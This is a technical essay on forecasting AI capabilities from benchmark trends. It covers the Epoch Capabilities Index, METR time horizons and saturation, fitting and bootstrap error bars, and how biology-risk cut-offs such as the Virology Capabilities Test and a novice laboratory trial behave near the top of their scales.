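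The same problem affects forecasts of autonomy. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Claude Opus 4.6 scores five points above GPT-5, whose horizon on METR's newer suite is about 3.5 hours, so the predicted horizon for Opus 4.6 is about seven hours. METR estimated about 12 hours. Estimates of horizons that long are imprecise, but one would expect a model that is unusually good at software to exceed the prediction.

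The general index includes little direct evidence about biology or hacking. Its 59 benchmarks include two hacking suites, Cybench and ExploitBench, but not WMDP, a set of multiple-choice tests of hazardous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge. A general index could therefore stay on trend while one of these skills jumped.

One reply is to build a separate index for each domain. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates the models' capabilities using only one domain's scores. Before doing this for hacking, Epoch AI added 34 cyber benchmarks and refitted everything. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an earlier version of the hacking index, with about fifteen benchmarks, and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the hacking trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months).

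This shows that a domain index can detect a jump in one skill, but the index can't show whether hacking has improved faster than other skills over several years, because Epoch AI's method scales every domain to rise at the general index's pace. There is no equivalent index for biology.

Another approach is to estimate several abilities at once. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto published an early method that used principal components, which are weighted combinations of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. A few components explained much of the variation, and within a model family they rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Greg Burnham later analyzed nearly the same data as the stitching paper and found that two components explained most of the variance. One was general capability, and the other was a profile typical of Claude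 models, strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. This supports using a general index as a first approximation, but most of the benchmarks in these analyses didn't test dangerous skills.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extends the item-response formula to four abilities. Each benchmark has four weights, and the model's weighted abilities replace the single *C*. The abilities that emerged were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, long agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. WMDP's biology and chemistry tests were among those that best defined the science axis. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single index.

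The data are barely enough for it, though. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated fits produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as each new release in a model family probably improving on the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed 18 older or smaller models differently on the agentic axis.

The formula also lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. That assumption may be wrong for building a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack, where failure at one step can stop the whole effort. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires every skill at once, but the fit did not converge.

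A separate axis doesn't settle what the tests measure either. The best model scored 87.5% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 60.5% for domain experts. The researchers say this reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. For a dangerous skill, it is probably best to forecast a domain index or a single relevant suite, and to use the general index as a check where the domain has few scores.

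### Are equal steps really equal?

According to Epoch AI, a ten-point gain on the ECI should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The data can't establish this, because the size of a step depends on the S-curve that the researchers chose. Let *K* = e^*C* be a new measure of capability. The stitching formula becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (e^*D* / *K*)^*α*),

which predicts exactly the same scores. But if *C* rises by 0.55 every year, *K* grows by 73% every year. The same history is steady linear progress in one unit and exponential growth in the other. This is also how METR's formula works, with *h* in place of *K*. The straight line of the ECI and the steep exponential of the time horizons can therefore describe much the same progress.

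Even the logistic shape is optional. The stitching paper also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variance compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. With the straight line, a rise from 50% to 60% and one from 89% to 99% are equal gains in capability. With the logit, the higher rise is six times as large. That is a reasonable assumption about difficulty, but these data don't prove it.

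People's impressions are inconclusive. When the researchers included older models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.0, although many users found the later step less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have hidden the size of the change, and that the estimates for early models are unreliable.

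The choice of unit can change a forecast date. In the earlier example, extending *C* in a straight line from 2.65 to 3.2 takes one year, while extending *K* in a straight line at the previous year's pace takes 1.7 years. There is a good practical reason to extrapolate *C*, even if its units have no deeper meaning, because its past is closer to a straight line. A straight line in *K* would have predicted too little progress year after year. The method does not force the frontier to rise steadily in *C*, since the fit uses no release dates.

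Linking the scale to something outside the benchmarks makes its units easier to interpret. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from models' results using item response theory, then matches those estimates to human completion times. It can then use models' performance on a task to predict how long the task would take a person.

Progress in human time can be measured in hours or in doublings. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours. In hours, that increase was larger than all the progress from the first language models to Opus 4.5. In doublings, it was only 1.3, compared with about 13 between GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, and Opus 4.5. A claim that AI progress is linear or exponential is therefore unclear without a unit, but a forecast that a model will complete eight-hour tasks by a certain date can be checked in either one.

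## Measuring models that solve nearly every task

A suite's hardest tasks limit how much ability it can measure, even though the ability scale itself has no upper limit. If a model passes every task, the results show only that its ability is above some lower bound. Any more precise estimate comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

METR's time horizon suite reached this point in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report in The Decoder. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. When METR added the model to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at the 131-day doubling time in *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January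 2026 revision of the suite.

### Five long tasks

Suppose a forecaster has only five tasks, each of which takes a person 16 hours. If the model solves a share *p* of them, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of

*h* = 16 × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*) hours,

where *β* is the slope of the curve.

| Tasks solved | Horizon if *β* = 1 | Horizon if *β* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 11 hours | 8 hours |
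| 3 of 5 | 24 hours | 31 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 64 hours | 161 hours |
| 5 of 5 | No finite estimate | No finite estimate |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic, since METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply roughly that value. With that slope, solving a fourth task multiplies the estimate by five.

The lower bound is much less sensitive to the slope. A model has at least a 5% chance of solving all five tasks only if its chance on each is at least 0.05^(1/5), or 55%. That requires a horizon of at least 19.5 hours if the slope is 1, and 22 hours if it is 0.6.

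METR fits its curve to all the tasks, which makes the estimate more stable than in this example. But the shorter tasks help mainly by determining the curve's slope, so the estimate for a very capable model depends partly on how it did on tasks that were easy for it.

Running the same long tasks more often adds little. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated attempts were independent, a model would get the same result on every attempt for about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual figure was 83%. More tasks would help, and the gain is easy to estimate. With *n* independent tasks on which the model has a 50% chance, and a known slope, the standard error of ln *h* is about

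2 / (*β*√*n*).

If the slope is 1, five tasks determine the horizon to within a factor of 5.8 in either direction (95% confidence), and 30 tasks determine it to within a factor of two. If the slope is 0.6, the same precision requires nearly three times as many tasks.

METR's intervals have widened as models have improved. The upper end of GPT-5's interval is about four times the lower end. For Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours and an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper end is more than 12 times the lower end. The lower end is close to the estimate for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally but still concluded that a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 had been much too low.

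The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but that doesn't necessarily mean METR measured Mythos Preview better. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from the existing data and refitting the curve. No draw can include a 60-hour task, because the suite has none. If a model solves every long task on every attempt, it will also do so in every draw, and the interval will leave out much of the real uncertainty.

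### How much the analysis matters

In March 2026, Alexander Barry examined for METR how much the horizons depend on choices in the analysis. METR had already found that its fitting software mistakenly included regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values, and that this had made every model's curve too shallow.

A curve that is too shallow overstates a strong model's 50% horizon. If a model solves 80% of four-hour tasks, a curve with a slope of 2 falls to 50% at eight hours, while one with a slope of 1 reaches 50% only at 16 hours. The same error understated weak models' horizons, so it also made the trend slightly too steep. Removing the penalty on 3 March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress at the 131-day doubling time.

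The corrected fit is still sensitive to failures on easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. In the likelihood that METR maximises, a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts ten times as much as a failure on one with a predicted rate of 50% (ln 1000 = 6.9, compared with ln 2 = 0.69). These failures make the whole fitted curve shallower.

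Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results to perfect success on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

Barry then tried 11 alternative curves. Some allowed for a small chance of failure even on the easiest task, some gave less weight to surprising results, and others, such as a rolling average, assumed no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

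To compare the curves, Barry hid one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted the hidden results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian got the same result on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Their own, more flexible curves did better still, but mostly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the fits were nearly identical. None of these tests can show which curve is right beyond 30 hours, because the suite has no tasks that long.

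The choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and removing them changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded at one of these, training a small chat model, though Opus 4.5 never had.

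This pattern could mean the model had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems in general, which RE-Bench tests. Barry therefore thinks the drop shows how much a few tasks can influence the result. Even if the scores are genuine, those few tasks account for about three months of apparent progress at the 131-day rate.

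### Errors in the human times

The human times are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where METR has no successful timed attempt, it uses estimates, 80% of which are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

Counting every task longer than eight hours as eight hours reduced recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours. A few greatly overestimated task lengths therefore can't explain the long horizons.

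Barry also used a method called SIMEX, which adds noise to the human times, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36%. The correction is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data already contain had effects ranging from no change to a 150% increase.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
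|---|---|
| METR's corrected fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Perfect results on tasks under 15 minutes | About 9 h |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
| Noise correction | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

Most of Barry's alternatives give lower 50% horizons than METR's published figure, though generally within its confidence interval. Combining two of them, as in the last row, lowers the estimate almost to the bottom of that interval.

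Other corrections go in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would change if the error grew with task length. For example, METR may have assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

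### Revising the suite changes the trend

METR was already building longer tasks in late 2025 because models could complete many of the existing ones, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The revision it released in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

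The new tasks made the estimates more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the rest.

The revision also changed the trend, because GPT-4's horizon fell while those of newer models rose.

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
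|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old results for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The change in the doubling time since 2023 is large enough to matter for forecasts. Going from Opus 4.5's revised horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes to a 40-hour work week takes 2.9 doublings. Counting from the model's release in November 2025, horizons would reach 40 hours in March 2027 with the old doubling time, December 2026 with the new one, and August 2026 with a doubling time of 89 days.

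METR attributes most of the changes in individual horizons to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It had also moved to different testing software, so it ran three models on the new tasks in both systems. The results were nearly the same. For example, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes in the old system and 119 in the new one. The two trends also use somewhat different sets of models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the original 33.

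METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, each doubling time measures progress on its own mix of tasks, and neither is simply a correction of the other. A forecaster would need models tested on both suites to join the old and new estimates into one trend line.

The extra room at the top didn't last long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the revised suite as "now nearly saturated".

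### Remedies and their side effects

Adding longer tasks is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive. People typically make about four timed attempts at each METR task. At $150 an hour, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $24,000, and 30 such tasks would cost $720,000. Estimating the times instead of measuring them is cheaper but brings back the errors that Barry found.

Longer tasks may also differ in kind from shorter ones. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI may not hold beyond the current range. If difficulty hardly rises between 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement could take a model across that range, and its horizon would appear to jump.

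METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones. The longer tasks cover the work-week tasks that Faisal says the best models can now do, but their human completion times are estimates, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the tasks that require judgment.

These open-ended tasks give models more room to improve, but they can be too hard for every model. For example, every model effectively scored zero on designing useful AI evaluations. A suite that every model fails gives only an upper bound on ability and, like a suite they all pass, can't rank the models.

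A second remedy is to limit tokens. A tight limit makes models fail more often, so the suite can distinguish between them again. But the scores then measure what a model can do with few tokens, which may be far below what a well-funded attacker could get from it. For this reason, METR checks that each model had enough tokens. A limit also may not prevent saturation, since Mythos Preview solved AISI's longest hacking tasks despite one. It is safer to publish token-limited scores as a separate series.

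The evaluator can also require higher reliability. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, well within the range the suite covers. If it doubled every 131 days, it would take about 16 months to reach 16 hours. But 80% horizons are more sensitive than 50% horizons to the choice of curve, as Barry's results show. They may also be the wrong measure of danger if an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

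The last option is to report a bound, as METR did with "at least 16 hours". This reflects the limits of the data, but it distorts the trend if a forecaster treats the bound as an exact value. Suppose five models released four months apart have true horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, and the suite can't measure anything above 16. Entering the last three as exactly 16 hours creates a false slowdown, with a fitted doubling time of eight months instead of four.

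Leaving out the last two models would avoid this false plateau but would also discard the evidence that they exceeded 16 hours. The better method is the one for results reported as "below threshold", with the direction reversed. If a candidate trend predicts a log horizon of μ for a model, and horizons scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of σ, the probability of a horizon above 16 hours is

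Φ((μ − ln 16) / σ).

If σ is 0.5, a trend that predicts 32 hours gives this result a probability of 92%, and one that predicts eight hours gives it 8%. The bound is therefore strong evidence against the slower trend, but it can't distinguish well between faster ones, because a trend that predicts 64 hours gives the same result a probability of 99.7%.

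## Forecasting thresholds set near the top of a benchmark

Developers often set their cut-offs near the top of a benchmark, where scores give only bounds on the best models' ability. Building a biological weapon, for example, takes laboratory knowledge and much else, so a low score on a test of that knowledge is good evidence that a model is safe, but a high score is only a reason to investigate further. A developer will therefore want to set the cut-off high to avoid false alarms. But few tasks separate models near the top, so small errors in the score or the ceiling cause large errors in the forecast date.

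### When a tenth of the tasks are faulty

Suppose that models' success on a suite's sound tasks follows a logistic trend and gains 0.725 logits every six months, about the pace in the earlier example of three early scores. A forecaster assumes a ceiling of 100%. In fact a tenth of the tasks are faulty and no model can pass them, so the true ceiling *L* is 90%. The forecast date for a score of *p* is then too early by

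(6 / 0.725) × ln((1 − *p*) / (*L* − *p*)) months.

For a cut-off of 80%, the logarithm is ln(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.69, and the true date is about 6 months later than the forecast. For a cut-off of 88%, it is ln(0.12 / 0.02) = 1.79, and the true date is about 15 months later. Months in the table start from the date when models solve half of the sound tasks.

| Cut-off | Forecast with a 100% ceiling | True date with a 90% ceiling | Delay |
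|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 70% | 7.0 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 11.5 | 17.2 | 5.7 |
| 88% | 16.5 | 31.3 | 14.8 |
| 90% | 18.2 | Never | – |

Early scores give almost no warning of this.

Scoring errors also matter more near the top. With the 90% ceiling, the score rises by 2.7 points a month as it passes 50%, so a one-point error moves the forecast date by 11 days. As it passes 88%, it rises by only 0.24 points a month, and the same error moves the date by four months.

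### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety. Virologists wrote the questions and reviewed each other's. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one, so guessing succeeds one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

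OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 36 expert virologists scored 22.1% on average. Models passed that level early. *AI and Biological Risk* reports a score of 43.8% for OpenAI's o3, which beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to their specialties.

| Model | Release | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 48.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% |
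| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 55.8% |

VCT scores have barely moved since April 2026. They rose 0.55 logits in the year from o3 to Mythos Preview, and at that rate would have reached about 63% by September. The shortfall of five points is under two standard errors on a test of about 300 questions, so it is only weak evidence of a plateau. But the test clearly no longer ranks the leading models. When Anthropic recently updated its software for running VCT, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

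The ceiling could be well below 100%, because all-or-nothing marking magnifies errors in the answer key. If a question has seven statements and the key is wrong on 7% of statements, a virologist who judged every statement correctly would score about 60% (0.93⁷). The 7% is hypothetical, but it shows how a modest error rate could produce a plateau at the level where models now score. Only an audit of the unsolved questions could determine whether models have reached a ceiling or progress has paused.

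Published VCT scores also come from different sets of questions. OpenAI uses 322 questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 in the full test and excludes the 172 that need images, while *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses a text-only set of 101.

Evaluators also count refusals differently. Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's own test, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct answers. SecureBio tested an earlier version, left refused questions out of the total, and got 57.8%.

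### Cut-offs in the companies' system cards

Both companies have two biology thresholds. The lower one concerns helping people with little training make known weapons, and the higher one concerns new weapons. The cut-offs for the lower threshold sit at very different points on their scales. Scores in brackets count refusals as correct.

| Test | Company | Cut-off | Basis of the cut-off | Score, September 2026 |
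|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Anthropic | 22.1% | Average expert | 58% |
| VCT | OpenAI | 31% | 80th-percentile expert | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| TroubleshootingBench (faults in unpublished protocols) | OpenAI | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 experts | 48.4% (63.5%) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended (faults in published protocols) | OpenAI | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 experts | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | OpenAI | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63.3% (90%) |
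| Long-form virology, two tasks | Anthropic | 80% | Company's judgment | 81% and 87% |
| Evading DNA-order screening | Anthropic | 10 of 10 pathogens | Top of the scale | 1 of 10 |

High thresholds cause the most trouble for forecasts. On the first long-form virology task, Opus 4.6 scored 79%, and Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 both scored 81%. A forecast of the crossing date would have depended on a difference of two percentage points. On the second task, the score fell from 94% for Mythos Preview to 87% for Mythos 5.1, which is hard to interpret as a trend.

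OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16, so its score is below the cut-off if refusals count as failures and above it if they count as successes. OpenAI says Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training. A forecaster who extrapolated scores that count refusals as successes could therefore mistake an increase in refusals for an increase in capability.

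Developers can also change cut-offs. In April 2026 Anthropic defined high concern on the DNA-screening test as evading every screening method for at least one pathogen. By September the definition required evading every method for all ten pathogens. Anthropic now plans to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work biologically.

A cut-off based on expert scores can still be imprecise. With 12 experts, the true 80th percentile could plausibly lie almost anywhere in the top half of their scores, and even that range, from the sixth-highest score to the highest, has only a 91% chance of containing it.

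OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test may be saturated and that TroubleshootingBench is close to saturation, and it is considering retiring both. Anthropic's April card had already omitted the biology tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated. A developer may regard a benchmark as nearly saturated while the raw score is still below 50%, as OpenAI does with TroubleshootingBench.

For the higher threshold, OpenAI has set four preliminary cut-offs well above current scores, on tests that use unpublished laboratory data. It consulted 14 outside experts on three of them. So far, little can be forecast from comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the best score rose from 0.30 to 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60, so two more gains of that size would reach it. On ranking how well coronaviruses enter cells, the score rose from 0.43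 to 0.45 against a cut-off of 0.75, so reaching it would take 15 more gains of that size. On predicting whether altered viral shells assemble properly, the score did not rise.

These tests also have ceilings, because laboratory measurements are noisy and even a perfect prediction of the underlying biology wouldn't match them exactly. Repeated measurements would show how high a score is possible, and whether 0.60 or 0.75 is near the top.

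### What a pass means once every model passes

Suppose 99% of dangerous models would pass a test and only 10% of safe ones would. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by 9.9. If general progress later raises the pass rate of safe models to 95%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.04. A forecaster can still predict with confidence that the next model will pass, but can infer almost nothing from that about whether the model will be dangerous.

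Evaluators then rely on human judgment. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to plan an attack with the model's help and rate how much it helped. Anthropic uses a scale from 0 to 4, and in April it treated a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of the lower threshold and a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts (and no fewer than three) as a sign of the higher one. Biology experts gave Mythos Preview a median of 2 and no 4s, and Mythos 5.1 got the same result in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also concludes that the model should count as past the lower threshold but not the higher one. A five-point scale can miss a lot of progress between 2 and 4.

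*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees with Anthropic's verdict on that model but objects that the verdict depends too heavily on a few people. Only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons. One gave it 0, and the other two rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist. The critique also found no new automated test for the higher threshold since May 2026.

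Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, likewise accepts the verdict on the next model but asks what higher number would have changed it. Mowshowitz quotes graders' estimates that reproducing participants' work without the model would take 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. This measure looks promising for forecasters because working days have no ceiling, so a trend in them could continue, although the figures are graders' guesses.

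Trials with people give firmer numbers, but a high cut-off can cause the same problem there. Anthropic asked PhD biologists to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and counted how many of 18 possible fatal errors each protocol contained. The cut-off was an average below 1.8 errors, which means avoiding more than 90% of them. The protocols averaged 5.6 errors with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to finish and the others had three, so it is uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was more or less helpful than Opus 4.5.

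### A trial in a working laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether help from models carries over to physical work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of summer 2025, including o3, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety filters were off.

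The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that carries a fluorescent marker. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

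| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (P = 0.059). Participants with models got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

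This is a small effect for models that included o3, which scored twice the experts' average on VCT. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Two fifths of the group with access to models never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In AISI's trial, by contrast, using models multiplied the odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7. Much of the benefit models provide in writing protocols may therefore not carry over to lab work.

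The trial doesn't show that models are harmless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested models that were more than a year old by late 2026.

### Is a test that every model passes still useful?

The argument for keeping such a test is that it gives early warning at low cost. VCT costs far less than eight weeks of laboratory time, and it gave early evidence that models had expert-level knowledge of troubleshooting. If a new model fails, the developer has good reason to skip the expensive trials. In the example above, even when nearly every safe model passes, a failure cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of five. The test also remains informative about weaker models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found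 that its model, which anyone can download, scored about level with the human experts, near the cut-off.

However, a lower threshold that every frontier model crosses can't show that the danger is rising. A developer that has already added safeguards for that threshold learns nothing when another model crosses it, and a forecaster sees the same result whether or not the models are improving.

Both arguments hold because they concern different uses of VCT. It makes sense to keep VCT as an alarm but stop treating the date models cross its threshold as a forecast of danger. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one of the replacements now appearing, an exploratory OpenAI test in which models estimate whether an unpublished experiment will support a hypothesis. The test draws on only 21 experimental results so far, too few to measure a trend precisely.

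### Setting a cut-off that can be forecast

A threshold is easiest to forecast when it lies near the middle of the benchmark's range and above current scores. On the trend used earlier, going from 20% to 55% takes 13 months, which leaves time to prepare. If current models score only 2%, the shape of the S-curve is too uncertain to give a reliable date.

If the threshold is near the top of the benchmark, the evaluator can add harder tasks. Suppose a dangerous model would score 88% on the present suite, which is a logit of 2. On tasks two logits harder, with the same slope, that model would score 50%. The required ability would be the same, but the delay caused by undetected faults in 10% of the tasks would fall from about 15 months to less than two.

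The evaluator also has to settle the scoring rules before the models approach the cut-off, including the exact questions, how refusals are scored, the number of runs and the margin that counts as a crossing. With 322 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 2.8 points, or about one month of progress where the trend is steepest. Testing a version of the model without safety training, as Anthropic does for many of its biology tests, mostly removes the problem of refusals.

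In trials with people, a success rate near the middle of the range is just as important. *AI and Biological Risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey that included a hypothetical in which AI helps 10% of non-experts synthesise influenza. That outcome is closer to real harm than any quiz score, but it is so rare that measuring it requires a very large trial. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model and 1.4 times as many succeed with one, a trial needs about 1,500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 55% to 69%, as on the cell-growing task, takes about 200 per group.

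A trial can then help set the cut-off on a cheaper test. The 2025 trial links models that scored up to about 44% on VCT to an estimated 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory. Repeating it with newer models would show whether people succeed more often as scores rise. VCT is a poor scale for this because its scores have stalled just under 60%. The next trial should therefore use models already scored on a harder test.

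## Error bars for a trend drawn through few models

Even if the threshold is well chosen, a forecast date depends on a slope estimated from perhaps ten models. That slope can be misleading for several reasons, and each needs a separate check.

| Source of uncertainty | What could have been different | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The suite could have contained other tasks | Bootstrap over tasks |
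| Models | Developers could have released other models | Leave out one model at a time |
| Start date | The forecaster could have begun the fit earlier or later | Refit from several dates |
| Form of the curve | Another curve might fit equally well | Fit several curves |
| The process | Progress could speed up or stall | Errors of past forecasts, and judgment |

AISI's hacking time horizons are a useful example because AISI published an estimate and a check on it, and new models then overtook both. The tasks are self-contained and test skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. AISI timed human experts on over a third of them and uses expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and AISI has only a few human timings for the six that take eight hours or more. AISI fits an exponential to the frontier models' 80% horizons, measured at a fixed budget of 2.5 million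 tokens per task.

The February 2026 estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time covers the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so AISI concluded that the trend did not depend on individual models. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both this trend and the November 2025 trend, which had a doubling time of 8 months. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks on every attempt, and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

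### Redrawing the tasks

Like METR, AISI bootstraps the band around each model's horizon, redrawing the tasks and runs 1,000 times. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses a simpler bootstrap for Cybench, with three attempts at each task. It redraws only the tasks, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and it keeps all three attempts at each task drawn. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 86.3%, with a 95% interval from 76.9% to 94.9%.

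The scores are consistent with 39 tasks, or 117 attempts. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so treating all 117 as independent would give an interval that is too narrow, about 80% to 93%.

GPT-5.5 scored 94.0% on the same test (87.2% to 99.2%), so the two models' intervals overlap. But a redraw with many hard tasks lowers both scores. When the researchers compared the models on the same redrawn tasks, GPT-5.5 led by 7.7 points (1.7 to 15.4), so its lead is probably real.

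For the same reason, a trend's slope is more certain than the individual horizons it is fitted to. According to METR, the choice of tasks often makes a single model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Yet *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a doubling time of 207 days with a 95% interval of only 166 to 240 days. The crossing date is more exposed to the choice of tasks, since a selection that doubled every model's horizon would bring the date forward by one doubling time, or 4.7 months on AISI's trend, without changing the slope.

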